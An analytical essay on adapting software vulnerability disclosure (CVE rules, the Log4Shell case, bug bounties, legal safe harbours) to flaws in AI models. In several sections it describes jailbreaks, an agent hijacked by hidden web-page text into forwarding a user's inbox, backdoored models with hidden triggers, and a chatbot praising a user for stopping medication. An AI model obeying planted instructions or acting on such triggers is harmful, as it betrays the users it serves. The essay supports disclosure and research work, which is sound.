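# Software vulnerability disclosure, bug bounties and standards bodies as models for governing flaws in AI models

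## How software flaws are handled, and how AI failures differ

A software vulnerability is a weakness in a program that someone can exploit to read or change data without permission, or to take a service offline. Since the late 1980s, companies and governments have built institutions to deal with these weaknesses. Finders can report them in private, a shared catalogue gives each one a name, and a common scale rates their severity. Some suppliers run bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders for reports of flaws, and standards bodies write down the accepted practice. AI developers now borrow much of this for their models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed twelve channels for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Anthropic's runs on HackerOne and one of OpenAI's runs on Bugcrowd, both of which are platforms that host bug bounties.

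Software security mostly separates technical discovery from impact governance. Technical discovery means finding, reproducing, naming and describing a flaw. Impact governance means deciding how much the flaw's effects matter, who must act, and who is responsible for the harm. It is unclear how far this separation can apply to AI, because people often cannot describe an AI failure without first agreeing that its effects are bad.

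The most widely used definition of a software vulnerability comes from CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the shared catalogue. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that, when exploited, harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a stated or implied security policy. Confidentiality is about who can read the data, integrity is about who can alter it, and availability is about whether the system works when people need it.

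Outsiders find many of these weaknesses, even when suppliers are careful. A supplier mainly tests the uses it has in mind, and often doesn't know where its code will be used. There are more outsiders, and they try things the designers never considered. Longpre and colleagues similarly argue that AI developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, especially in settings they did not foresee, and that external reporters add subject knowledge, independence and speed.

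### From secrecy to coordinated disclosure

Long before computers, people argued about what someone who finds a flaw should do. In the nineteenth century, locksmiths disagreed over whether to tell the public about weaknesses in locks or keep them within the trade.

The case for keeping a software flaw secret until it is repaired is that someone who runs a mail server, for example, usually cannot write a patch for it. Publishing the details before the supplier has a repair therefore mostly helps attackers, including unskilled ones who would never have found the flaw alone. Advocates of full disclosure, meaning immediate publication of everything, answer that customers cannot demand a repair for a flaw they have never heard of, and that a supplier told only in private has little reason to hurry. Much of the disagreement is about whether attackers already know of the flaw, in which case secrecy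 protects them instead of users. Researchers have independently found the same flaw often enough that nobody can safely assume they were first.

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, spread across the young internet. In response, the US defence research agency DARPA directed the creation of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) in Pittsburgh, now part of Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC acts as a go-between, working privately with the supplier before publishing the flaw, usually alongside the supplier's own advisory. If the supplier refuses to act or cannot be reached, CERT/CC typically publishes anyway after a fixed time. The core of coordinated vulnerability disclosure is to tell the supplier first, keep the flaw private for a period (the embargo), and publish once there is a repair or the agreed time runs out. The deadline is meant to stop suppliers from delaying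 repairs, as full-disclosure advocates complained they did, and the embargo is meant to avoid leaving users defenceless. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, attacked full disclosure as "information anarchy". The alternative was called "responsible disclosure" until Microsoft asked people to say "coordinated" instead.

Coordination among many parties also requires a common name for each flaw, and until 1999 there was none. Each database and scanning tool used its own labels, so comparing the output of two vendors' tools took a lot of manual work, according to the CVE Program. David Mann and Steven Christey of the MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit, proposed a common list at a workshop in January 1999. The CVE Program's *History* says the CVE list opened to the public that September with 321 entries, and that 29 organisations had declared 43 products compatible with it by December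 2000. In 2002 NIST, the US standards agency, recommended that federal agencies use the names.

### Log4Shell, step by step

Log4j is a free Java library that programmers use to keep logs, which record what a program does. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, and thousands of other software packages contain it. In July 2013 a community member submitted a feature that let log messages trigger lookups of outside data, and the project reviewed and accepted the code. The feature contained a vulnerability, later nicknamed Log4Shell, that let an attacker who could get chosen text into a log make the server fetch and run the attacker's code. Nobody reported it to Apache for eight years. The fullest account of what followed is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the first inquiry by a panel that the US government set up to study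 major cyber incidents.

**Discovery and private report.** On 24 November 2021, a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud emailed Apache a description of a flaw, the location of the faulty code, screenshots and a proof of concept (a working demonstration). *CVE-2021-44228*, Apache's public advisory (Goers, 2021), credits Chen Zhaojun with the discovery.

**Repair.** The flaw had been reported privately, but Apache judged an embargo impractical because so many products used the library. Its maintainers began reviewing fixes in public on 29 November, merged one on 5 December and tagged a near-final version on 6 December, without issuing a security advisory. On 9 December the Alibaba engineer wrote again to warn that people were discussing the flaw on WeChat, where a Chinese security firm, BoundaryX, had posted a redacted screenshot of an exploit. The Cyber Safety Review Board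 thought it reasonable to suppose that someone had worked out the exploit from the near-final version, but could not verify this. The only sign it found of anyone using the flaw before 9 December was activity on 1 and 2 December that looked like someone testing the engineer's demonstration.

**Identifier, patch and publication.** Apache brought its release forward and, on 10 December, published version 2.15.0, the advisory and the identifier CVE-2021-44228. It could assign the identifier itself because it is a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation authorised to issue identifiers within an agreed scope. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had no power over most users of the library. CISA's *Apache Releases Log4j Version 2.15.0 to Address Critical RCE Vulnerability Under Exploitation* (2021), published the same day, only encouraged them to upgrade or apply a workaround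 immediately.

Analysts at NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored the flaw 10.0, the maximum, on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An attack was simple and required neither privileges on the target nor action by a user.

Within two hours of publication, one company saw a spike in scanning for vulnerable systems. Five days after disclosure, the network firm Cloudflare observed 400 exploitation attempts per second. Defenders struggled to tell attackers from researchers scanning for good reasons. The attention also led to the discovery of four more Log4j vulnerabilities before the end of December, three of which led Apache to issue further releases.

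**Government orders.** On 17 December CISA went from encouraging action to ordering it. *Emergency Directive 22-02 Mitigate Apache Log4j Vulnerability* (2021) gave federal civilian agencies until 5 pm on 23 December to list every system that accepted data from the internet, check each for Log4j, and patch, protect or remove anything vulnerable. Agencies also had to assume that intruders had already got in, look for them, and report by 28 December what they had done. In January the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, warned private companies that it would pursue those that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data.

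One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours responding to the flaw in Apache's Log4j library. The Cyber Safety Review Board still expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer, partly because Apache has no list of who uses the library. The Board also found that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts predicted. The evidence for this is weak, as the Board acknowledged, because many organisations collected no data on Log4j attacks and reporting was largely voluntary. Patching may also have prevented some of the predicted attacks.

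The Board's chair, Robert Silvers, praised the Alibaba engineer to reporters for following best practice, CBS News reported. But according to OODA Loop's *Alibaba Suffers Government Crackdown Over Log4j*, China's industry ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from a threat-sharing platform for six months because the company had not told the state about the flaw within the required two days. The Board asked the Chinese government about a sanction but got no answer to that question. If the reports are right, the company followed the Chinese rule by emailing Apache, since the rule requires an immediate report to the manufacturer, but broke it by not also telling the government in time. Coordinated disclosure does not require that second report.

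### Who does what

| Role | Task | In the Log4Shell case |
|---|---|---|
| Finder | Discovers the flaw, shows that it is real, reports it | Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba Cloud |
| Supplier | Confirms the report, writes and releases the repair | Apache, then every vendor with Log4j inside its own product |
| Coordinator | Passes reports between finders and several suppliers | Chen wrote to Apache directly; a Carnegie Mellon team later worked with CISA on industrial control systems |
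| CVE programme | Gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability one identifier, through its numbering authorities | CVE-2021-44228, which Apache assigned |
| Scoring body | Maintains the severity scale (FIRST, a forum of incident response teams) or applies it (NVD) | NVD's score of 10.0 |
| Standards body | Turns shared practice into written guidance | NIST's earlier advice that federal agencies use CVE names |
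| Regulator | Orders action or penalises inaction | CISA's directive; the Federal Trade Commission's warning |

The CVE Program's role is deliberately small. Its *A Look at the CVE and CVSS Relationship* (2018) states that CVE supplies identifiers, and that anyone who wants a severity score must get it through CVSS, a separate programme. The CVE Program also does not require its numbering authorities to follow any particular disclosure policy. The NVD takes no part in disclosure or in publishing CVE records. People can therefore agree on a flaw's identifier while still disputing how severe it is and whether its finder behaved well.

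The separation is not complete. A numbering authority may attach its own CVSS score to a record, and the NVD has shown that score beside its own analysts' score since the change announced in *CVSS/CWE from CVE List now Supported!* The authority is often the software's supplier, which has an interest in the score. Still, the two jobs drew on different evidence in December 2021. The 10.0 score for the Log4j flaw was based on the code and described how easily an attacker could use the flaw. CISA justified its order by citing attacks already under way, the likelihood of more, how common the software was in federal systems, and what a break-in could expose, most of which could not be learned from the code.

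### What goes wrong in AI systems

Describing failures of AI models requires a wider vocabulary. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, with or without an attacker. A hazard is a set of conditions that could lead to an incident, and an incident is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has occurred. They define "vulnerability" almost exactly as they define "hazard", and treat the first as the security profession's term and the second as the safety engineer's. The CVE definition of "vulnerability" is narrower, and more useful for seeing which AI failures the software process already fits.

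Five invented but ordinary cases show the range.

- A user wants instructions for making a poison, which the developer trained the model to refuse, and finds an input that gets them anyway. This is a jailbreak.
- An AI agent, meaning a model that can act through tools such as a browser or an email account, gets the task of summarising a web page. Hidden text on the page tells it to forward the user's inbox to a stranger, and it does.
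- A model answers an unrelated question with a real person's phone number, which was in the text it learned from.
- A model that ranks job applications gives identical CVs lower marks when the name suggests a particular ethnic group.
- A person in distress tells a chatbot that they have stopped taking their medication, and the chatbot praises their courage.

The hijacked agent most resembles Log4Shell, because in both cases the system treated text as a command when it should have treated it as data. The leaked phone number is clearly a breach of confidentiality, though there may have been no attacker. With the jailbreak, the "attacker" is the developer's own customer, and the person at risk may be somebody else. The biased ranking has no attacker, and the fault shows only in a comparison across many applications. A security engineer would find no intrusion in the chatbot conversation. Calling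 the reply a fault requires a judgement about how one ought to speak to a person in that state, and that judgement is part of impact governance and comes before discovery.

### Four assumptions behind the software process

AI developers do not yet agree on what to accept as a report. In December 2021, by contrast, nobody disputed that letting strangers run code on a server violates its security policy, so the argument was about speed. Longpre and colleagues found that scope varied widely across the twelve channels. Google, for instance, distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack, accepts three in its vulnerability programme and directs content violations elsewhere.

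Flaws in language models are harder to reproduce than flaws like the one Chen reported. Chen could send Apache's maintainers a demonstration to run against the same version of the code. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same input may produce a harmful answer once and a refusal the next time. The exact product is also harder to identify. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to act on a report, they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the user's location, but most reporting systems collect only the model's name or leave the rest to free text.

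Software flaws can usually be repaired one at a time. An administrator could check whether a server ran Log4j 2.15.0, the first fix for the Log4Shell flaw, or an older version. The repair was untidy, and three more releases followed in December 2021, but each closed a specific hole. CVE counts vulnerabilities partly by whether a supplier could fix each one independently of the others. An AI model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical values that are set jointly during training, so there is usually no faulty line to delete. Developers can retrain the model or add a safeguard classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests or outputs. Either may make a failure much rarer without ruling it out.

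Apache was the one supplier responsible for the faulty code and could correct it at the source, although many other vendors then had to update their own products. Some AI flaws affect models from several developers at once, with no common source to correct. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who asked them where to report such flaws. The answer was often to submit reports to several systems, each with its own form, because recipients do not pass reports on by default. Responsibility can also be divided within a single product. When hidden text on a web page hijacks an agent, one company may have trained the model, another may have connected it to the user's email, and a third party wrote the text.

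## Deciding whether an AI failure counts as a vulnerability

Before a failure can receive a CVE identifier, someone has to decide that it is a vulnerability, usually a numbering authority. The authority is often the supplier of the faulty product. Since 25 August 2026, the authorities have worked from version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's rules. Most of the provisions on what counts as a vulnerability use "should" or "may" instead of "must", so a lot depends on judgement.

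Three AI failures show where these rules give a clear answer and where they don't. The first is a jailbreak that gets dangerous instructions out of a model. The second is a poisoned model, whose training an attacker has tampered with so that it misbehaves whenever its input contains a hidden trigger. The third is a biased classifier, such as one that ranks CVs unfairly by ethnic group.

### The definition and the need for a security impact

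The first half of the CVE definition is about confidentiality, integrity and availability. A model with a hidden trigger fits it because the attacker who planted the trigger can control some of the model's output, which is a loss of integrity. A jailbreak normally doesn't fit, because a customer who gets dangerous instructions from the model hasn't read anyone else's data, altered anything or interrupted the service. Such a jailbreak can count only under the second half, as something that lets a person violate a security policy.

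The CVE rules do not define "security policy", and it is unclear whether the term covers a rule against giving out dangerous instructions. A developer that trains its model to refuse such requests, and runs classifiers to catch what gets through, has a policy meant to protect people. But that policy limits what customers may learn from the system, while a security policy in ordinary software governs who may do what to it. A biased classifier violates a policy of equal treatment, and possibly the law, but neither that policy nor the law is a security policy in the usual sense.

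The CVE Program also advises authorities not to count anything without a security impact. Its examples of an impact are more access for an attacker, less availability, and any other violation of security policy, so whether the jailbreak counts again depends on the undefined phrase "security policy". For a biased classifier, the answer depends on the product, so an authority cannot decide by studying the model alone. Suppose a face-recognition lock wrongly matches strangers from one ethnic group more often than others. The statistical fault is much like the one in the CV ranker, but here it lets strangers unlock other people's doors, so it would probably count.

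### The supplier's own finding

If a supplier determines that its product has a vulnerability, the other authorities should agree. This makes sense because suppliers know their products and rarely have a motive to invent faults in them. An AI developer could therefore probably get jailbreaks of its own models into the catalogue just by calling them vulnerabilities.

There is no matching rule that others should accept a supplier's denial. The authority with the most appropriate scope, often the supplier, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. What happens after a refusal depends on whether the failure is public:

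- If it is public, and the authority refuses, stays silent for 72 hours or has announced in advance that it will not assign, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of numbering authorities. A Root that finds a vulnerability must have another authority assign the identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal.
- If it is not yet public and the authority finds no vulnerability, the finder has to use the programme's dispute procedure.

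If the supplier is not a numbering authority and will not request an identifier, the finder can request one directly from MITRE. MITRE accepts the request if it judges the claim unique and valid under the rules.

### Bypassing a safeguard that was never perfect

Under the rule that matters most for jailbreaks, an authority should not treat the ability to get past "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability. Antivirus scanners are the obvious case, because every scanner misses some malware and an identifier for each miss would be useless. A safeguard classifier is also an imperfect detector, so on a plain reading of the rule, most ways of getting past one are not vulnerabilities.

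The CVE Program gives two examples of exceptions. One is a specific vulnerability in how someone implemented the technique, such as a programming error that switches the classifier off. The other is a technique that is "fundamentally ineffective", for which the rules set no threshold. A jailbreak that works on almost every forbidden request would be good evidence of this, but one that works once in fifty attempts on a single topic would not. Most cases probably lie between these two. The rule also may not cover refusals that the developer trained into the model itself, because those are part of the product's behaviour rather than a separate detector.

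The previous version of the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules*, from May 2025, had a different exception, under which a bypass could count as a vulnerability if the product explicitly claimed to detect a specific pattern and failed to do so. If a developer advertised a classifier for one kind of weapon, a bypass of its product was therefore more likely to count than a bypass of a rival's product that made no such claim. The new wording removes that disadvantage, but outsiders can no longer use the exception to hold developers to their claims.

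CVE identifiers were already being assigned inconsistently to flaws in machine-learning filters in 2019. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes two cases from that year. A weakness in the model behind Proofpoint's email protection received an identifier. CERT/CC published a note about a way to bypass Cylance's malware detector, but that flaw received no identifier.

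A separate rule covers the poisoned model. Under it, products that someone has modified to become malicious, including those with backdoors, "may" be vulnerabilities. A model that learned a bad habit from web text nobody planted is harder to classify, since nobody modified the model. The rules also forbid assigning identifiers to weaknesses built in deliberately for education or research, so a backdoored model that scientists release for study should not get one.

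### Whether each fault can be fixed on its own

Authorities decide whether to count one vulnerability or several by asking whether the flaws can be fixed independently. This is usually easy to answer for a poisoned model, because the supplier replaces the bad file with a clean one. For jailbreaks, it is often impossible to know in advance. Two differently worded inputs may get the same forbidden answer, and retraining may stop both or only one. An authority that is unsure should assign a single identifier. If authorities applied this rule strictly, hundreds of jailbreaks of one model could end up under one identifier, and an administrator would learn very little from it. Retraining a biased classifier raises a similar problem, because a change that helps one group of applicants can hurt another.

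The CVE Program wants identifiers assigned whether or not a fix is available. AI failures often can't be completely fixed, so a CVE entry for one might be of limited use, but the rules don't make that a reason to refuse it.

### How far the definition can bend

Under the rules, an authority may not refuse an identifier solely because the product uses AI. If it can't decide after a good-faith effort, it should lean towards assigning one, so that people can at least discuss the "vulnerability-like" issue. If a consensus develops around such issues, the programme must consider changing its rules.

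Changing expectations can also turn something acceptable into a vulnerability. The CVE Program gives the example of network protocols that send data unencrypted, which people once tolerated and now often don't. Customers may likewise come to expect a model's refusals to hold, and a jailbreak that doesn't count as a vulnerability today might then count as one, even if the model hasn't changed.

Roots can also adapt the definition by giving the authorities beneath them extra guidance, so that the programme can fit the definitions of different industries, technologies, legal systems and cultures. Any additional rules apply only to those authorities, need approval from the organisation above the Root and may not contradict the main rules. A Root for AI companies could thus declare that breaking a published safety policy violates a "security policy". The drawback would be that the same jailbreak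 might be a vulnerability in one branch of the programme and not in another.

The programme has so far struggled to agree on AI. At a December meeting of the CVE Board (2024), which governs the programme, a member warned that without guidelines, outside organisations might set the scope instead. The AI working group then surveyed its members on which cases should get identifiers, and the CVE Board (2025) heard in January that the results were "surprisingly mixed". By October the group had drafted a playbook for companies releasing AI products. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the group stressed that most problems arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. The August 2026 rules list no changes specific to AI.

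### NVIDIA's case against identifiers for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* expands on the working group's point. A model is a file of numbers, called weights. A framework loads the file and runs it, and an application connects it to users, data and tools. NVIDIA argues that exploitable weaknesses are in the framework and application code, so CVE identifiers should be assigned there.

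NVIDIA thinks people who propose a CVE for a model are usually describing one of three things: an ordinary bug in the surrounding software, a supply-chain problem such as tampered weights, or a statistical property of models, such as memorising training data, bias, or being easy to mislead. NVIDIA would track supply-chain problems by other means. It does not regard the statistical properties as vulnerabilities, and leaves it to the application's designer to contain them.

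NVIDIA compares jailbreaking a model to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into, say, a search box. The database works as designed, and the fault is in the application that passed it the attacker's text. NVIDIA argues that a jailbroken model likewise applies its weights exactly as trained, and that the application should have detected or limited the attacker's queries.

NVIDIA proposes two questions for any suggested model CVE:

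1. Did the model fail at its intended job of turning inputs into outputs, and did that failure breach a security property?
2. Does the problem belong to this one model, so that an identifier would help users find and repair it, or would the entry only describe a kind of attack that works on every model?

NVIDIA expects the answer to both questions to be no in almost every case. The exception is deliberate poisoning that leaves a reproducible backdoor in a particular set of weights, which is a discrete file that people can track and stop using. Even then, NVIDIA often prefers checks on where data and weights came from.

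This argument works well for the hijacked agent that forwards a user's inbox to a stranger. The application's developer can release an update that makes the agent ask before sending email, and an administrator can check whether it is installed. If the CVE were for the underlying model instead, the administrator would have no update to install.

NVIDIA's argument is less convincing for jailbreaks, because it depends on what "intended" means. If a model's intended function is to apply its weights, no jailbreak is a failure. But developers work hard to train models to refuse certain requests, and if refusal is part of the intended function, a jailbreak is a failure. The SQL comparison has a similar weakness. A programmer can prevent SQL injection by sending the user's text to the database separately from the command. Language models have no equally dependable way to separate the two, so the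 application's developer may get the blame for something nobody knows how to prevent.

NVIDIA's second question is also stricter than the CVE rules. SQL injection, for example, is a class of attack that works on many products, yet each vulnerable product can get its own CVE identifier. NVIDIA could fairly argue that an entry is pointless if it would apply to every model on the market and give no one a better version to move to. Some jailbreaks fit that description, but others work on one version of a model and fail on the next.

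### What OpenAI and Anthropic exclude

OpenAI is a CVE numbering authority for its own products. Its November 2025 CVE policy covers technical security vulnerabilities that could compromise its systems, data or distributed software (OpenAI, 2025). It excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and policy bypasses, although it calls them "AI model safety vulnerabilities". OpenAI asks people to report these through other channels.

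OpenAI also generally does not assign CVE identifiers to problems on its own servers. This matters as much as the exclusion of jailbreaks, because most people use OpenAI's models on those servers and could not install a fix themselves. Even if OpenAI started to treat jailbreaks as security problems, few would get an identifier under its present policy. The CVE Program does accept entries for products that exist only as hosted services, and has a special tag for them.

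The policy looks like an advance announcement that OpenAI will not assign identifiers for jailbreaks. If so, the CVE rules let somebody who has published a jailbreak ask for a Root's decision, which should come within days. A finder who keeps the jailbreak private, as coordinated disclosure requires, has to go through the dispute procedure instead. The rules would therefore give finders a bad incentive to publish jailbreaks rather than report them privately.

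Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) likewise excludes adversarial testing of its models and problems with the content of their answers, and gives a separate address for reporting jailbreaks. Anthropic became a numbering authority on 28 July 2026, according to Callahan's *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*, so it too is now the first to decide whether a flaw in its own products counts as a vulnerability.

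AI vendors accept many reports about models, even though NVIDIA would not assign CVEs to the problems reported. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined vendors' disclosure policies and found eligibility rates above 80% for data poisoning, model extraction (copying a model through its answers) and inference attacks, which reveal what was in the training data. A company can want to hear about a failure, and even pay for the report, without agreeing that the failure belongs in a public catalogue.

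### Judging a model by its developer's own description

Cattell and colleagues start with the failures excluded so far. They define a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design. Intent is what the developer says the system is for and how well it should perform. Scope is its limits, including known problems that the developer cannot or will not resolve within a year. A flaw doesn't require an attacker, and the same behaviour can be a flaw in one product and acceptable in another.

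The developer publishes both in an extended model card, a document that describes an AI system. In one of the paper's sample statements of intent, the developer promises images that are safe for children and free of demographic bias. In another, a malware detector should wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless files and miss 10% of malicious ones, measured on each large customer's data. The process then goes as follows.

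1. **Report.** A user submits sample inputs with the outputs that the model should not have produced, and explains how they contradict the card. One sample is enough to file a report.
2. **Triage.** The developer, or someone it authorises, checks that the samples support the claim. If they don't, it rejects the report on technical grounds.
3. **Review.** The developer decides whether the behaviour is within scope and violates the intent. It may also ask for more data, or reject the report because the samples are statistically unrepresentative.
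4. **Appeal.** After any rejection the user can go to an independent panel. The panel can ask the developer for supporting data and examine it in private if it is too sensitive to show the user.
5. **Recognition.** If the panel sides with the user, it recognises the flaw and the developer has to start work on it. The system keeps the samples and retests later versions, since a flaw can come back after retraining.

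The appeal matters because a developer is often the only party that can check a claim about its own model. It also protects developers, since a user with an agenda can pick a few bad answers from millions of ordinary ones. Working out how many samples are needed to prove a flaw is a separate statistical problem.

By this test, the biased CV ranker is a flaw if its developer promised equal treatment in the model's card. A poisoned model is almost always a flaw, since no developer would list an attacker's trigger among the model's purposes. Whether a jailbreak is a flaw depends on the card. Cattell and colleagues contrast Meta's extensive card for Llama 2 with the sparse one for a model from the French company Mistral, which intended it as a base for other people's systems. One of their sample scope statements describes a language model with no protections and puts prompt injection, the kind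 of attack that hijacks an agent, out of scope.

### Narrow scopes and vague promises

That sample statement shows how a developer could keep flaws off the record by disclaiming them. If the card for a CV-ranking model lists demographic bias as a known limitation, reviewers will reject a report of bias, however many applicants it affects. A developer that promises a lot will then have more recorded flaws than a careless rival that promises little. The 2025 CVE rule on explicit claims created the same incentive to promise less.

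A developer that sets a narrow scope risks losing customers, because the scope is public. An employer's lawyers would notice a model card that admitted to unresolved ethnic bias. But this risk only matters to the developer if customers read the card and can choose another product, and job applicants don't choose the software that ranks them.

For general-purpose models, Cattell and colleagues add a "common use" clause, which brings a use within scope once enough people use the model that way, even if the developer never intended it. If many people in distress turned to a chatbot for medical advice, for example, the developer could not dismiss a report of dangerous advice because the product was meant only for office work. Cattell and colleagues don't set the threshold, which could be a percentage of users or a number of deployments. They expect companies to identify common uses themselves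 at first, so a developer would be measuring whether its own responsibilities had grown.

When someone reports a problem in a use that the card does not cover, the panel checks whether the use is common, assesses how severe and widespread the harm is, and consults the developer. It can then bring the issue into the process immediately, suggest interim measures or a change to the card, or call for public disclosure even though the issue is out of scope. The panel therefore weighs the harm before deciding whether the failure officially counts, which combines technical discovery and impact governance in one step.

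A different problem is that a vague enough card would leave the panel writing the policy it is supposed to apply. A promise of images "free of demographic bias" states no margin of error, so on a strict reading any deviation is a violation. Cattell and colleagues expect that the panel might decline to recognise an error within industry standards, but it would then be applying the industry's standard instead of the card's. Two promises can also conflict, as when a moderation system is meant to be politically neutral and one political group breaks the system's other rules far more often.

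A published behaviour specification could fill some of these gaps. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, describes how the company wants its models to behave, and it applies across products rather than to a single model. If a specification prohibits models from encouraging dangerous decisions, someone reporting the chatbot that praised a user for stopping medication can quote that passage, and the developer can't easily reply that the behaviour was intended. Instructions on how a model should treat commands it finds on a web page come close to a security policy even in the CVE sense.

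But such a document has its own problems as a standard for identifying flaws, and the developer can still rewrite it. It describes what the developer is aiming for, and every model sometimes falls short, so it would need error rates like the malware detector's before a panel could tell a flaw from an ordinary mistake. Much of it also consists of values that have to be balanced against each other, and two careful readers may disagree about whether an answer was honest or cautious enough.

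### Who should adjudicate

Cattell and colleagues suggest that expert panels already proposed for auditing AI systems could also hear these appeals. They cite as precedents the Roots in the CVE programme and the appeal and mediation services of Bugcrowd and HackerOne. But a Root applies one definition to everyone, and the bounty platforms earn their money from the companies whose decisions they review. Cattell and colleagues do not explain who would appoint or pay the panel, or what would happen if a developer refused to hand over its data.

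Auditors with the necessary data could measure how often a model marks down applicants from one ethnic group, but they have no special authority to decide how much of a difference is acceptable. An anti-discrimination regulator or a court has that authority, at least where a law applies. The people the model ranks also have a stake that neither the developer nor the finder shares. It would make sense to let a technical panel publish its measurements even before anyone has settled whether they amount to a flaw.

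The CVE programme already does something similar with contested entries, marking the record as disputed and attaching an explanation. In October 2025, according to the CVE Board's minutes, some participants wanted a group with several perspectives to make final decisions on records that stay disputed. Others preferred to show both sides on the record and let users decide how to respond. Leaving the decision to users works for an administrator choosing whether to install a patch, but a job applicant assessed by an AI model has no comparable choice.

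## Legal permission to test AI systems

Looking for flaws in a system can break a law or a contract. Testing Log4j didn't carry this risk, because Apache publishes the code and Chen Zhaojun could download it and attack a private copy. But someone who wants to test ChatGPT has to use OpenAI's servers, through an account that OpenAI can close.

Fear of punishment also affects what people do with the flaws they find. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* how researchers who are unsure what they are allowed to publish may tell only close contacts. The developer may then never get the private report that coordinated disclosure depends on.

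### What the law forbids

Two US laws matter most to people who test software. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation, or going beyond the access one has been given. It carries criminal penalties, and companies can also sue under it. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 generally makes it unlawful to circumvent a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work (U.S. Copyright Office, *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control*, 2024).

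Most software is under copyright, so a researcher who bypasses a digital lock to examine a program may violate section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, even on a device they own. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the Copyright Office's advice. One exemption covers security research, but only on a lawfully acquired device or with permission from the computer's owner or operator.

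In May 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy, *9-48.000*, defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability. Researchers must work in a way designed to avoid harm and use the results mainly to make that kind of device or service, or its users, safer. Looking for flaws in order to extort the owner doesn't qualify.

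Prosecutors also may not bring a case merely because someone broke the terms of service of a website open to the public. But if the owner expressly revokes permission, for example in a clear cease-and-desist letter, the department treats any later access as unauthorised. Defendants can't enforce the policy in court, and it doesn't stop a company from suing.

### How a company's safe harbour works

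A company can remove much of the remaining risk, because both laws depend partly on whether it gave permission. In a safe-harbour clause, the company authorises good-faith research on its systems in advance and promises not to take legal action over it.

HackerOne, the bug bounty platform, has offered its customers a standard clause for security research since 2022. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* says a good clause should protect researchers by default, without first requiring them to accept particular terms. A company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and it should not withdraw the protection afterwards. If the two sides disagree, HackerOne tells them to look to best practices and standards, but it does not name anyone to settle the dispute.

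GitHub, which hosts software projects, promises not to pursue civil or criminal action, or notify the police, over accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty policy. A company can make this promise only for itself, so it doesn't protect the researcher from another company whose product the flaw also affects. GitHub therefore shares details of the report with the other company only after that company commits not to take legal action against the researcher.

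### Why testing AI is riskier

A tester who wants to know whether a model will give instructions for making a poison has to ask for them. A poisoner would send the same request, and the developer's usage policy forbids it from anyone. In ordinary use of a hosted model, the most likely penalty is a suspended account, which ends the research even if no one goes to court.

By early 2024, Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts used for public-interest research. Midjourney, an image generator company, had suspended the most. It repeatedly banned an artist who was investigating whether its images plagiarised existing work, without refunding the artist's subscriptions. Of the seven companies in the 2024 review, only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed any evidence of an appeals process.

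Some of those companies already had safe harbours, but mostly for traditional security problems such as breaking into accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith, so a researcher could follow every published rule and still not know whether the protection applied.

Safe harbours that cover only security research exclude a lot of AI research. IBM (2025), for example, limits its safe harbour to testing or investigating "a security flaw or vulnerability". That would probably cover testing whether hidden text can hijack an agent, but probably not whether a model ranks CVs unfairly, deceives its users or encourages a distressed person to stop taking medication. The disagreement over which AI failures are vulnerabilities therefore also affects who can safely look for them.

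It is hard to tell how much research these risks prevent. Longpre and colleagues relied on informal discussions with people who had chosen to do this work, so they missed anyone who was too worried to start. They also withheld most details of the suspensions to protect the researchers. They did observe an incentive to study milder problems, such as harmful text instead of harmful images. Much of the research used Meta's Llama models, which people can download and attack without an account.

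### The 2024 safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to commit to not suing researchers and to not cutting off their access to the model, since protection from lawsuits is of little use to someone who has lost access. Both commitments would cover research into any behaviour that the usage policy forbids, not just security flaws.

Under the legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to threaten or bring legal action against good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure policy. Specifically, it would:

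- make no claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act for circumventing its protections
- treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar state laws
- waive any terms of use that would prohibit the research, for that purpose only
- make known that the researcher acted in good faith if somebody else sues.

Under the technical safe harbour, the developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts and would not restrict research on the grounds that the results might hurt the company. It would also offer independent and timely review of research proposals, provide a transparent way to appeal suspensions, and reinstate wrongly penalised accounts.

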